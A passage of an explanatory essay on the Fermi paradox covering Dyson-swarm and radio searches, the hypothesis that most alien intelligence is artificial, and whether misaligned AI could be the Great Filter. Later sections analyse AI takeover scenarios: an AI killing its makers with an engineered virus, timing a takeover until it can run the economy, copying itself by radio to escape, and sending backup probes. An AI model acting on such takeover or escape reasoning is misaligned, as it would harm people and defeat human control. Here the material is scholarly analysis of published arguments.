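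Ren, Garrett and Siemion soon cast doubt on the candidates in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), which reported radio sources close to A, B and G on the sky. M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that strong, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do. If dust obscures such a galaxy, the galaxy is almost invisible to optical telescopes but bright in the two WISE bands that made the seven stars look strange. WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometers or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometers (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it would record the star and the galaxy as one object.

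*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) used sharper radio images to show that G's radio source is an active galaxy about 5 arcseconds from the star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues measured whether the infrared light was centered on the star for the other six candidates and three weaker ones, H, I and J. They found clear evidence of contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, marginal evidence for E, F, H and J, and none for D and I.

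Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm around either star would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so its glow should coincide with the star. At 15 micrometers, D's own star supplied only about 2 percent of the light. Background galaxies therefore explain five of the original seven candidates, and probably the other two, A and F, as well. Candidate I has no such explanation yet, but neither did D before the Webb observations. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), also in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing unusual about the stars themselves.

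The original team had considered background galaxies and expected about two chance alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues, several of whom belonged to that team, explain that this estimate counted too few stars. The original team had multiplied the chance of an alignment by the 200,000 stars with good infrared detections. But some stars had good detections only because a galaxy lay behind them, so the alignments could have happened to any of the five million stars in the full sample. The same chance per star then gives about 60 cases, though Zackrisson and colleagues do not trust this figure either, since other steps would have removed many of them. Anyone who picks the oddest few objects out of millions will mostly collect rare coincidences. The same caution applies to another search, which found 54 stars with excess infrared light, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025).

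Even if every candidate were explained, that would not show that the five million stars have no swarms. The selection would also have discarded a real swarm that overlapped a galaxy, or one with panels big enough to make the star flicker. An earlier paper from the project covered more than 100 million stars and set an upper limit of roughly one swarm per 100,000 stars in the most favorable case. Across the whole Galaxy, that limit would still allow a million swarms. It counts every natural source of excess infrared light as a possible swarm, so the true number may well be zero. The data rule out swarms around a large share of the Milky Way's stars, but they do not rule out many civilizations that each enclosed only one star.

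The searches are even less able to rule out civilizations like ours. Griffith and colleagues note that humanity's solar panels fall short of covering the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

### Radio searches

A radio search can detect much smaller amounts of power, but only if somebody transmits a signal and it reaches us while we are listening at that frequency. Most searches look for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them.

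The largest program is Breakthrough Listen. Its survey of 1,327 nearby targets would have detected narrowband signals of about 10¹³ watts, according to *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026). That is the power a transmitter would need if it radiated equally in all directions. A large dish can look equally bright with far less power by focusing it into a beam, but only listeners in the beam can detect it. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports that modern searches of this kind could pick up a transmitter like the radar of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico from roughly 30 to 160 light-years away. At the same sensitivity, they would miss nearly all of Earth's other transmissions.

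Wider searches are less sensitive. The OVRO-LWA search covered the visible sky at low radio frequencies, with potentially millions of stars in view at once, but a transmitter 33 light-years away would have needed 1.2 × 10¹⁴ watts to be detected, and one 3,300 light-years away would have needed 10,000 times as much.

In his own search, Croft did not assume that a signal would occupy a narrow range of frequencies. Modern transmitters on Earth, such as mobile-phone networks, increasingly spread their power over many frequencies, and the usual search software would miss them. He looked for any unexplained radio emission between 2 and 4 gigahertz from 210,191 stars within 330 light-years, using sky maps made from 2017 to 2026. In the first round of maps, 51 stars reliably coincided with a radio source. Fifty are natural emitters, and the other source turned out not to be at the star. From measurements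 at every star, Croft concluded that fewer than about one in 6,700 of the single, broadly Sun-like stars he could test hosts a steady transmitter above 10⁹ watts per hertz.

The typical detection threshold for a single star was 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz, about a million times the Earth's present leakage and a thousand times what Croft's sources predict for a civilization that uses all the sunlight reaching its planet. A transmitter broadcasting at that level across the whole band and in all directions would need several times the power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. The search could therefore find a deliberate beacon aimed at us, but not the leakage from a civilization like ours.

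Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, argues that searchers should ask what a sender would do. As Croft recounts the argument, a nearby civilization that wanted contact would continuously beam strong signals at a few hundred Earth-like planets. If so, the silence from nearby stars is stronger evidence against such civilizations than the sensitivity figures suggest. But it is evidence only against civilizations that want contact, and an AI pursuing some other goal might have no reason to seek it.

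The most famous candidate signal is the "Wow!" signal, which the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977. Nobody has detected anything from the same position since. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* describes a recent proposal that the signal came from a cloud of hydrogen briefly lit up by a burst from a magnetized star. None of the other candidate radio signals the paper lists has been confirmed either.

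Radio astronomers have surveyed millions of stars, on and off, over about seven decades. As Kipping says in Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Find Alien Civilizations?*, that is a tiny fraction of the Galaxy, and counting stars overstates the coverage. A search also has to use the right frequency, at the right time, with enough sensitivity, and the chances of meeting each condition multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a survey covers a million of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars and a tenth of the frequencies a sender might choose, and that each sender's beam points at the Earth for one hour in a thousand. The survey would have a one-in-a-billion chance of detecting any particular sender. Even with a million senders in the Galaxy, it would almost certainly detect nothing.

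Kipping is still confident that the Galaxy is not full of radio transmitters, and he is right about loud ones that run all the time. Radio silence is only weak evidence against transmitters that are rarer, fainter or intermittent. Breakthrough Listen is expanding its coverage by analyzing data from observations that other astronomers direct. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026) reports that one such survey draws its targets from a list of about 32 million stars.

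### What could be hiding in the Solar System

Hart began with the absence of aliens on Earth. Zuckerman extends this to the whole Solar System, inferring from the lack of evidence for alien probes that no civilization has passed within about 100 light-years of Earth in the past few billion years.

The inference is good against visitors that took over the solar system. Machines that copied themselves until they ran out of material would have left no asteroid belt, and a swarm around the Sun would be hard to overlook. However, the selection effect that weakens Hart's Fact A applies here too. The inference is also poor against visitors that took a little material and moved on. Ellery argues that asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from natural processes, because a self-copying probe needs only modest amounts of common materials.

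A probe that did nothing would be even harder to find. Freitas's 500-ton replicator, if it were a solid ball of iron, would be about five meters across. In the asteroid belt it would reflect about 40,000 times less light than a rock one kilometer wide with a similar surface, and a telescope that detected it would show only a faint moving dot. It would also give off almost no heat of its own, so astronomers couldn't look for its waste heat as they do with Dyson swarms.

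Ellery says the search has neglected the Solar System and suggests looking on the Moon, which he considers the best place for a probe to set up a factory. If probes built nuclear reactors there, the waste could have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the lunar soil. He also suggests that a probe might have buried artifacts in exchange for the resources it used, where only a technically capable species would find them. This second idea depends on a very specific guess about how aliens would behave. Looking for reactor waste is a better test because it doesn't require the aliens' cooperation, but failing to find those ratios would rule out only probes that used reactors of that type in the places sampled.

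### What a first detection would probably look like

Every search detects the brightest objects most easily. Kipping (2025) therefore argues in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (from the Greek word for "last") that the first alien civilization we detect will probably be unusually "loud", and plausibly in a brief, unstable or final phase. In astronomy, the objects that are easiest to detect are often atypical. The first confirmed planets outside the Solar System orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets confirmed by December 2025 orbit pulsars. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although fewer than 1 percent of all stars are.

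His model compares the number of loud civilizations within detection range to the number of quiet ones. A source that is 100 times as luminous is visible 10 times as far away, and so throughout 1,000 times the volume. If η is the fraction of all civilizations' time that they spend being loud, and L₊ and L₋ are the loud and quiet luminosities, then

loud detections / quiet detections ≈ η × (L₊/L₋)^(3/2)

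If civilizations are loud for a millionth of the time, and more than 10,000 times as bright when loud as when quiet, most of those we detect will be loud.

Kipping then asks whether they would have enough energy to do it. If every civilization has the same energy to use over its lifetime and goes loud once, for a millionth of that lifetime (about four days in 10,000 years), it would have to release 1 percent of its lifetime energy in that time. He gives global nuclear war as an example of the brightest thing a civilization like ours could do.

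The result depends heavily on what fraction of civilizations ever go loud. The required share of energy is (t/f²)^(1/3), where t is the fraction of a lifetime spent loud and f is the fraction of civilizations that go loud. With t at one millionth, if only one civilization in 100 goes loud, it must release about 22 percent of its lifetime energy in the burst. If only one in 1,000 does, the burst must use all of its lifetime energy. The argument for short outbursts therefore works only if outbursts are common. The argument is much stronger for a civilization that stays loud for a long time and keeps acquiring new sources of energy, as an expanding one would, but such a civilization need not be near its end.

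Kipping concludes that astronomers should use instruments such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to monitor the whole sky for anything they cannot explain, instead of searching only for signals they have imagined in advance. The same bias limits what we could learn about the Great Filter from a detection. If the first civilization we find is destroying itself, we may have found it because its destruction made it bright, and it would be a poor guide to how most civilizations end.

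## Arguments that most intelligence in the universe is artificial

Several astronomers and philosophers think that intelligence elsewhere in the universe, if it exists, is mostly AI that developed from biological life. This view is called the postbiological universe hypothesis. If it is right, the Fermi paradox is mainly the question of why we have seen no sign of alien AI, although a Dyson swarm would look the same through a telescope whether animals or machines had built it.

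MacGowan and Ordway wrote in 1966 that a society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to take control, unless it keeps them much less intelligent than itself and regularly destroys them or wipes their memories. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" future in which machines displace humanity. The historian of science Steven Dick applied this thinking to the whole universe in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), arguing from three premises, about the age of civilizations, their lifetimes and how cultures change.

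### Dick's premises

Other civilizations could be billions of years older than ours. Dick assumed that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago and that intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth. The first intelligent species could then have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our own Galaxy four or five billion years ago. He also collected other astronomers' estimates, which brought the range of maximum ages to between 1.7 and 8 billion years, though the lowest figure is a median age and doesn't really belong in that range. An error of a billion years would not affect his argument, which needs a head start of only a few thousand years. The argument would fail only if intelligence evolved so unusually quickly on Earth that humanity is among the first.

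Whether old civilizations exist depends on how long civilizations last, which is the factor L in the Drake equation. Dick admitted that humanity is the only known example, and it shows only that L is at least 100 years. He thought that some part of civilization would survive even a nuclear war. An asteroid or comet big enough to make civilization collapse might hit the Earth every 300,000 years or so, and extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come every few tens of millions of years. A civilization that could not escape such disasters might therefore last anywhere from 100 years to tens of millions of years, while one that learned to prevent them or settled in space could last for billions.

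Dick's third premise is that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution. The capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, while technology now changes within a single lifetime. His Intelligence Principle holds that knowledge and intelligence drive cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved", because a society that refuses to improve it will lose to one that does. Genetic engineering can improve a brain only within the limits of its structure, so Dick expected AI to replace biological intelligence. By his estimate, a civilization is biological for about a century after it acquires radio and computers, a mixture of biology and machinery for up to 1,000 years, and artificial after that.

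The Intelligence Principle is the weakest part of this argument. Dick concedes that nobody has a widely accepted theory of how culture evolves on Earth, let alone elsewhere, and that he is extrapolating from current trends. His appeal to competition also assumes that rivals exist, but a united planet could ban advanced AI without losing ground to a rival. Dick replies that moral objections may lose their force over long periods. Hart's argument about motives supports this reply, because machines may need to take over only once. Dick also had to assume that machines can match human intelligence, which was much more contentious in 2003 than it is now.

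### Shostak and Schneider

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, argues mainly from timing. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, Shostak (2009) argued that a species develops synthetic intelligence soon after it invents interstellar communication technology. Astronomers searching planets with liquid water may therefore be looking for something that exists only briefly. In *Introduction*, Shostak (2017) estimated that machines with general intelligence follow radio by a century or two. He wrote that "we are engineering our successors" and that they will be able to design their own successors without waiting for Darwinian evolution.

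The philosopher Susan Schneider gives further reasons why machines would outperform their makers. *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020) notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. An AI can also copy itself, keep backups and survive conditions that would kill an animal, including interstellar travel. The speed comparison proves little, because computers were faster than neurons for decades before they could do much that people would call thinking. Her better argument is that brains are limited by skull size and metabolism, while machines have no comparable limits. She expects the transition to artificial intelligence to take only a few hundred years. *Alien minds* (Schneider, 2015) concludes that the most sophisticated civilizations will be artificial and superintelligent, able to exceed the best human thinking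 in every field.

She prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the boundary between biological and artificial intelligence is blurred. A species might enhance its own brains until they were superintelligent, without building what most people would call an AI.

### Counting by duration

Advocates argue that machines are in the majority because the machine phase of a civilization lasts much longer than the biological one. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2024) that machines may overtake humans within one or two more centuries and then persist for billions of years. If aliens develop similarly, we would be very unlikely to find them during their short biological phase.

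Suppose one technological civilization arises in the Galaxy every 1,000 years and stays biological for 1,000 years. On average, one biological civilization then exists at any time. If only 1 percent of civilizations produce machine successors, and these last 10 million years, a new machine civilization appears every 100,000 years and 100 of them exist at once. Machines then make up 100 of the 101 civilizations, or about 99 percent.

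In general, if B is the average length of the biological phase, M the average length of the machine phase, and f the fraction of civilizations that make the transition, then

machine share = fM / (B + fM)

The rate at which civilizations arise cancels out, provided it has been steady for at least as long as the machines last. Dick's own figures are more extreme. He assumed that every civilization makes the transition, and that the biological phase lasts 1,000 years and the machine phase a billion, so only one civilization in a million would be biological.

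The table keeps B at 1,000 years and varies the other two quantities.

| Fraction that make the transition | Machines last 10,000 years | Machines last 1 million years | Machines last 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

The result depends on machines lasting far longer than their makers, which is why it holds even if the transition is rare. In the worked example, machines last 10,000 times as long, and nobody has any evidence for that number. If 1 percent of civilizations make the transition, the machines must last more than 100,000 years to be in the majority.

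The calculation also assumes that civilizations without machine successors disappear quickly. B is an average, so a few very long-lived biological civilizations could raise it sharply. Suppose that 1 percent of civilizations become machines, as before, but another 10 percent stay biological and also last 10 million years. The machine share falls from 99 percent to about 9 percent. The argument relies most on the Intelligence Principle here, because a rare transition produces a machine majority only if hardly any civilization keeps its technology for millions of years without making that transition.

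### Would the machines carry on alone?

Machines might never become independent of the species that built them. Dougan (2026) argues this in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, as part of a theory that civilizations die out because they stop having enough children. In this theory, an intelligent species reaches the top of its food chain, reduces infant deaths, invents contraception and becomes rich enough that children compete with other things its members want. On Earth, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady.

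Dougan projects that this average will settle at about 1.35. Each generation would be about 36 percent smaller than the one before, and the population would shrink tenfold every 150 years, to 10 million people by 2549 and 10,000 by 3002. If the average instead fell to 0.6, only 10,000 people would be left by 2434. He expects machines to take over much of the work as people become scarce, but to remain tools that stop when the last human dies. He infers that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the Galaxy.

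That inference fails, because the sky would look just as empty if no other civilization had ever arisen. A machine also doesn't need consciousness to spread. Schneider thinks a superintelligent AI might do without it to be more efficient, as an experienced driver handles a familiar road without much conscious attention. A probe with instructions to mine, build and launch could follow them without being conscious. Dougan forecasts that people will live alongside ever more capable machines for almost 1,000 years. That would be plenty of time to launch such a probe, and people would have good reason to make their machines run without supervision.

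The population forecast is weak as well. It extrapolates a few decades of data over a thousand years and uses a single worldwide average, even though groups that keep having large families would make up a growing share of each generation. To be a Great Filter, depopulation would also have to stop virtually every species before it built machines that could continue without it.

A better version of the objection is that machines might become independent and then not last. They might fight one another, wear out, or destroy their makers and then fail themselves. Dick expected the opposite, because machines can repair and upgrade themselves, pass everything they know to their successors, and tolerate vacuum and radiation. These are good reasons to think machines could outlast animals, but they don't show that machines would last 10 million years. Spreading to other stars would help more, since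 no single local disaster could then end the civilization. But machines that spread, and so had the best chance of lasting that long, should also be the easiest for astronomers to see.

The machine phase may not be the last, either. Cirkovic (2018) argues in *Post-postbiological evolution?* that many postbiological civilizations would eventually reintegrate with the living world, until the products of their culture were indistinguishable from the natural environment. This return to biology would shorten the machine phase and blur the calculation's distinction between biological and machine intelligence. It would matter less to the Fermi paradox, which depends on whether something capable of spreading between stars persists, whatever it is made of.

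All these arguments rest on a single example, Earth, where the transition has not finished. People have built capable AI, but no machine civilization has replaced or outlived them. Advocates can reply that Earth need not be typical, because it would be enough for a small fraction of civilizations to make the transition. But we cannot tell from one unfinished case whether that fraction is 1 in 2 or 1 in a million. At 1 in a million, with the same durations as before, machines would be only 1 percent of civilizations. The hypothesis is therefore plausible, but the figure of 99 percent is an illustration rather than an estimate.

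### From missing aliens to missing machines

Dick's claim is about proportions, so it could be true even if there are very few civilizations. But combined with an optimistic Drake equation, it makes the silence harder to explain. In the made-up example given earlier for that equation, one new civilization appeared in the Galaxy every 20 years. If each lasted 1,000 years and left nothing behind, about 50 would exist now. If 1 percent left machines that lasted 10 million years, machines from another 5,000 civilizations would exist too.

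Most explanations for why we see no living settlers would also not apply to those machines, so the question becomes why we see no machines. Dick called this an AI version of the Fermi paradox. It arises whether the machines killed their makers, merged with them or outlived them.

Machines could be the great majority of civilizations and still a small minority of those that radio astronomers can detect, because their technology may change too quickly. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) supposes that a technology improves about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, between the time when we could first detect it and the time when something we cannot detect replaces it. At one doubling every five years, a civilization would be detectable for about a century. At one a year, which Garrett thinks possible for self-improving machines, it would be detectable for only about 20 years. He notes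 that searches would then mostly find the civilizations that develop slowly. However, a civilization would still give off waste heat after changing its transmitters, and Garrett recommends looking for that heat.

Rees and Livio deny that long-lived machines make the paradox much worse. They argue that natural selection made living things competitive, but that machines will not evolve that way and might lead quiet, contemplative lives. That may be true of machines that never reproduce, but once machines copy themselves with occasional changes, the variants that make more copies become more common, which is natural selection. Some machines might also live quietly and still expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilization could do most of its computing at home and still send probes that need few resources to nearby stars as a precaution.

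## Whether misaligned AI could be the Great Filter

If old civilizations tend to leave machines behind, the Great Filter must have stopped the machines as well as the civilizations that built them. Misaligned AI could plausibly destroy a civilization, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the missing machines, since an AI that had taken over a planet would be well placed to leave it.

### The case for an AI filter

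Besides superintelligent AI, Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes included nuclear war with much larger arsenals than today's, engineered germs, nanotechnology weapons, catastrophic physics experiments and a permanent global dictatorship. AI meets his requirement that nearly every civilization discover the technology better than most of these. A civilization might never build nuclear weapons, but AI is useful for almost everything, so somebody will want it. A civilization also could not avoid AI and still spread by machine, because self-replicating probes need AI to function, as Ellery notes. (A probe might manage with a much less capable AI than a takeover would require, so some civilizations could perhaps spread without ever facing the danger.)

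Garrett (2024) gives the fullest version of the case in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that AI, and later superintelligence, naturally emerges early in their technical development.

Garrett thinks the danger begins before AI becomes superintelligent, because rival groups will use it as a weapon. Machines that make military decisions in real time could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, possibly into a global nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its AI. A superintelligent AI would be dangerous because it would probably no longer need its makers. It might see their demand for energy and space as a nuisance, and it could kill them quickly, for example with an engineered virus.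 He doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, since an AI would gain little from a slow, fragile body that needs constant maintenance.

Garrett thinks the best protection is to settle several planets. If AI destroyed the civilization on one, the others might survive and learn from it, and they could test advanced AI in isolation. But AI can advance faster than settlement, because it depends mostly on computation and can help improve itself, while settlers have to cope with limits on energy and materials, medical problems and the harshness of space. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, and that a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. He expects other civilizations to develop superintelligence before they settle other planets too. Regulation might help, but he expects governments to compete, bend the rules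 and fall behind the technology.

Garrett concludes that almost all technical civilizations collapse before they become multiplanetary, which limits the time they spend communicating by radio to about 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 per year. For the chances of life, intelligence and technology together he takes another 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. The number of transmitting civilizations in the Galaxy is then

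N ≈ 0.01 × L

which gives one or two. Garrett points out that this agrees with the failure of radio searches to find anything.

This agreement with the searches is weak evidence for such a short lifetime, because much longer lifetimes agree with them too. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) argues that we should have noticed civilizations that last more than about 100,000 years and broadcast for much of that time. That limit is 500 times Garrett's upper figure, and it may still be too low. If civilizations lasted 100,000 years, Garrett's formula would put about 1,000 transmitters in the Galaxy, and existing searches could easily have missed them all.

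The result also depends on the optimistic value of 0.1. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the combined chance of life, intelligence and technology were one in a billion, the Galaxy would probably contain no other transmitting civilizations, even if each lasted a billion years, and AI would not be needed to explain the silence.

Settling other planets may also help less than Garrett hopes. It is a good defense against a virus or a nuclear war, but a superintelligent AI could follow the settlers by radioing copies of itself to their computers in minutes or hours.

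### The visibility objection

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Katja Grace (2010) considered an AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals. She pointed out that our star would then have passed the entire Great Filter, because the AI would itself be a visibly expanding civilization. If another civilization's AI had done the same, our part of the universe would already look different.

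Hanson accepted the point that year and applied it to other disasters. If our descendants' values drift from ours, that could be terrible by our standards, but it would not keep them from spreading. Likewise, "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that consume whatever they touch, could be part of a late filter only if it spread slowly.

The objection is easy to miss if "existential catastrophe" and "Great Filter" are treated as synonyms. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. An AI that killed everyone and filled the Galaxy with something worthless would meet that definition, but it would not be a Great Filter, because it would be visible from a great distance.

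Gregory Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, pointed out that if most of the filter lies ahead of us, many civilizations have reached our stage and then disappeared, and expanding AIs cannot be what usually ended them. (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI", an older name for roughly what is now called misaligned AI.) If expanding AIs are what usually ends civilizations, few civilizations can have reached our stage, and most of the filter lies behind us. Lewis did not conclude that AI is safe. If intelligent life had a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of arising on a given planet and then only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, the sky would be empty and the danger from AI would still be severe.

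Commenters on Lewis's post had trouble naming anyone who had seriously argued that AI was the filter. Garrett made that argument twelve years later, but his paper also supports an objection to it, that the AI could colonize space after destroying its makers. He writes that a postbiological civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy, yet he treats the absence of civilizations that span many stars as further support for a filter. That absence supports his argument only if the AI dies along with its makers. The nuclear war in Garrett's paper could have that result. The superintelligence that releases a virus would not, because it would kill the inhabitants and survive them, and it is better suited to colonizing space than they were.

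### How few exceptions the silence allows

Suppose that N civilizations have reached the stage of advanced AI, near enough and long enough ago for us to have seen what followed. Let p be the chance that any one of them produced a visible expander, whether the AI itself, its makers or both together. If the civilizations are independent, the chance that we see no expander is

(1 − p)^N

For a million civilizations and a p of one in 100, this is about e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. The table shows how small p has to be for an empty sky to have even a 5 percent chance.

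| Civilizations that reached advanced AI | Highest chance p that each produces a visible expander |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 in 100 |
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 50 million | 6 in 100 million |

The last row comes from Garrett's figures. Although he estimates that only one or two civilizations exist in the Milky Way at a time, his formula implies that a new one appears every century, which adds up to 50 million over five billion years. For AI to explain the silence, practically all of them must have failed to leave a visible expander. Even a filter that stopped 99.99 percent of them would let through 5,000.

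If only ten civilizations that we could observe ever reached advanced AI, AI could have stopped all ten even if no law of nature made that inevitable. But then almost all of the filter must lie earlier, since something kept the other stars from producing civilizations.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If some fact about physics or intelligence stops every AI from expanding, a million failures are no more surprising than one. Suppose, for illustration, that you give a 30 percent probability to almost nobody reaching advanced AI, 60 percent to a million civilizations reaching it and one in 100 producing an AI that visibly expands, and 10 percent to a million reaching it and something stopping every one. The empty sky nearly rules out the second possibility. Leaving aside adjustments for counting observers, the first rises to 75 percent and the third to 25 percent. A universal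 barrier is now more likely than before, but it is still only a third as likely as an early filter. The case for an AI filter therefore needs a reason other than the silence to think that AIs fail almost without exception.

### If the front moves almost as fast as its light

The visibility objection assumes that we would see an expansion before it reached us. We can see one only after its first light has arrived and before the front itself has. For an expansion that starts at distance D and moves at speed v, that interval is

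warning time = D × (1/v − 1/c)

where c is the speed of light. Take a start 100 million light-years away. At half the speed of light, the front takes 200 million years to arrive and the light takes 100 million, which leaves 100 million years of warning. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about one million years.

| Speed of the front | Warning from 100 million light-years | Share of the region reached by its light that the front has not yet taken |
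|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 100 million years | 87.5% |
| 80% of light speed | 25 million years | 49% |
| 99% of light speed | 1 million years | 3% |
| 99.9% of light speed | 100,000 years | 0.3% |

The last column ignores the expansion of the universe and compares two spheres, one filled by the light and a smaller one filled by the front. If expanders travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, then for about 97 percent of the civilizations whose expansion we might hope to have seen, the front would already have arrived and prevented our existence, so not seeing them tells us little. Only the remaining 3 percent count, which means a million civilizations provide as much evidence as 30,000 would if all of them counted. The ceiling on p therefore rises from 3 in a million to about one in 10,000. This does weaken the objection, but one in 10,000 is still a low ceiling.

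Such speeds may also be hard to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need antimatter to brake from 99 percent of the speed of light, and their fission and fusion probes are slow enough to give observers tens of millions of years of warning. Any expander that used a slower design would be easy to see, but every expander has a reason to hurry because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

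Commenters on Lewis's post argued over whether very fast expansion solves the paradox. One held that it does, because a young civilization would nearly always see an empty sky. Another replied that if fast expanders were common, they would have taken most of the places where new civilizations could arise, so most civilizations with empty skies would have lived earlier in cosmic history than we do. Both points are right. Speed explains why we see no expansion front, but not why none has reached us. Kipping estimates that one expander per billion galaxies, moving at near light speed, could have filled half the universe by now. How puzzling that is depends on how one counts observers. Very fast AIs would not be the Great Filter, because they would have already passed it and we would just be unable to see them yet.

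### What might stop the AI as well

Misaligned AI could be the Great Filter only if it eliminated its makers and then did not become visible itself. People have proposed several ways this might happen.

An AI that killed its makers and then collapsed could explain the Fermi paradox, but only if nearly every AI made the same mistake. It would inherit power stations, mines and chip factories that depended on millions of workers. If it acted before robots could replace those workers, it might last only as long as the spare parts. An AI clever enough to plan a takeover would have good reason to wait until it could run the economy. Some AIs would surely act too early, but it is hard to believe that 999,997 in a million would.

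The collapse would also have to come early. Ellery observes that a filter that comes after the first self-replicating probes is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, because the probes carry on regardless. If Armstrong and Sandberg are roughly right that machines could dismantle Mercury in a few decades, an AI could launch probes without surviving for long. The planet would also have to stay silent afterwards. Hanson asked whether a disaster that wiped out humanity would prevent other primates or mammals from evolving intelligence again. If they could, the delay before they did would hardly matter, as with Bostrom's recovering civilizations.

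The AI might also have no use for resources beyond the solar system. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates everyone's pleasure centers, arranges for the Sun to end early and shuts itself down. Another commenter answered that an AI trying to maximize its chance of success would still send out probes in case the plan failed. More energy and material help with almost any goal, so an AI would leave them alone only if it could fully achieve its goal without them or if the goal penalized taking more. Misaligned AIs might have such goals, but nothing about misalignment makes these goals typical. A developer who wanted a safe AI would be more likely to build in such limits deliberately.

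Recent writers have looked for reasons why any AI would fail to expand across the galaxy. *The Dark Planet*, a forum post, argues that the absence of Dyson spheres does not rule out AI as the filter, because physics and the efficiency of computing close to home could make expansion impossible or suicidal. The Russian astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in May 2026 that civilizations will let AI make their biggest decisions, and that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic expansion driven mainly by prestige or romance.

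Sergey Ivliev replies to Popov in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI with no interest in prestige might still want a backup. He compares the cost of a backup program, c, with the value V that the civilization places on its own survival and the chance p′ that a local catastrophe would otherwise end it. The program is worthwhile if

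p′ × V > c

By his estimate, a 10-kilogram probe would need about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer near the Earth in nine hours. Because a probe needs so little energy, even a small risk of catastrophe would justify sending a few. An AI would refuse only if it preferred more computing at home to a backup at every level of energy use.

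The inequality leaves out the risk that a distant copy could change its goals and return as a rival, which an AI might take seriously. It also does not apply to an AI that does not care what happens after its task is done. But Ivliev needs only some AIs to want backups, while Popov's explanation requires that almost none do. Kipping cites Jason Wright and colleagues' term for this weakness, the "monocultural fallacy", which they apply to explanations of the paradox that rely on everyone making the same choice. Ivliev's reply does not show that we would see these AIs, because an AI might send out many such small probes and still leave nothing visible to us. That helps AI as an explanation for an empty sky only if almost every AI stops at small probes and never builds on a large scale.

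An AI might instead destroy a civilization without being able to survive alone. This version answers the visibility objection most directly, because it leaves no successor behind. Examples include Garrett's AI-driven nuclear war and a germ that people designed with an AI's help. Dougan's machines would also depend on people, since they stop when the last human dies. But this kind of AI may be only a temporary stage. To explain the empty sky, it would have to destroy practically every civilization before anyone there develops AI that can run an economy without help.

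If that stage lasted 200 years and every civilization that survived it later expanded visibly, the risk of complete destruction would have to be about 6 percent each year for only 3 in a million to survive. If the stage lasted 50 years, the annual risk would have to be about 22 percent.

Differences between civilizations make the requirement harder to meet. If one civilization in 1,000 faced a tenth of the usual annual risk during the 200-year stage, perhaps because it had a single cautious government, nearly 300 civilizations in a million would survive, about 100 times too many. The safest few therefore matter more than the average. Garrett's reasons for expecting disaster, mainly rivalry between nations and slow regulation, come from the politics of one planet.

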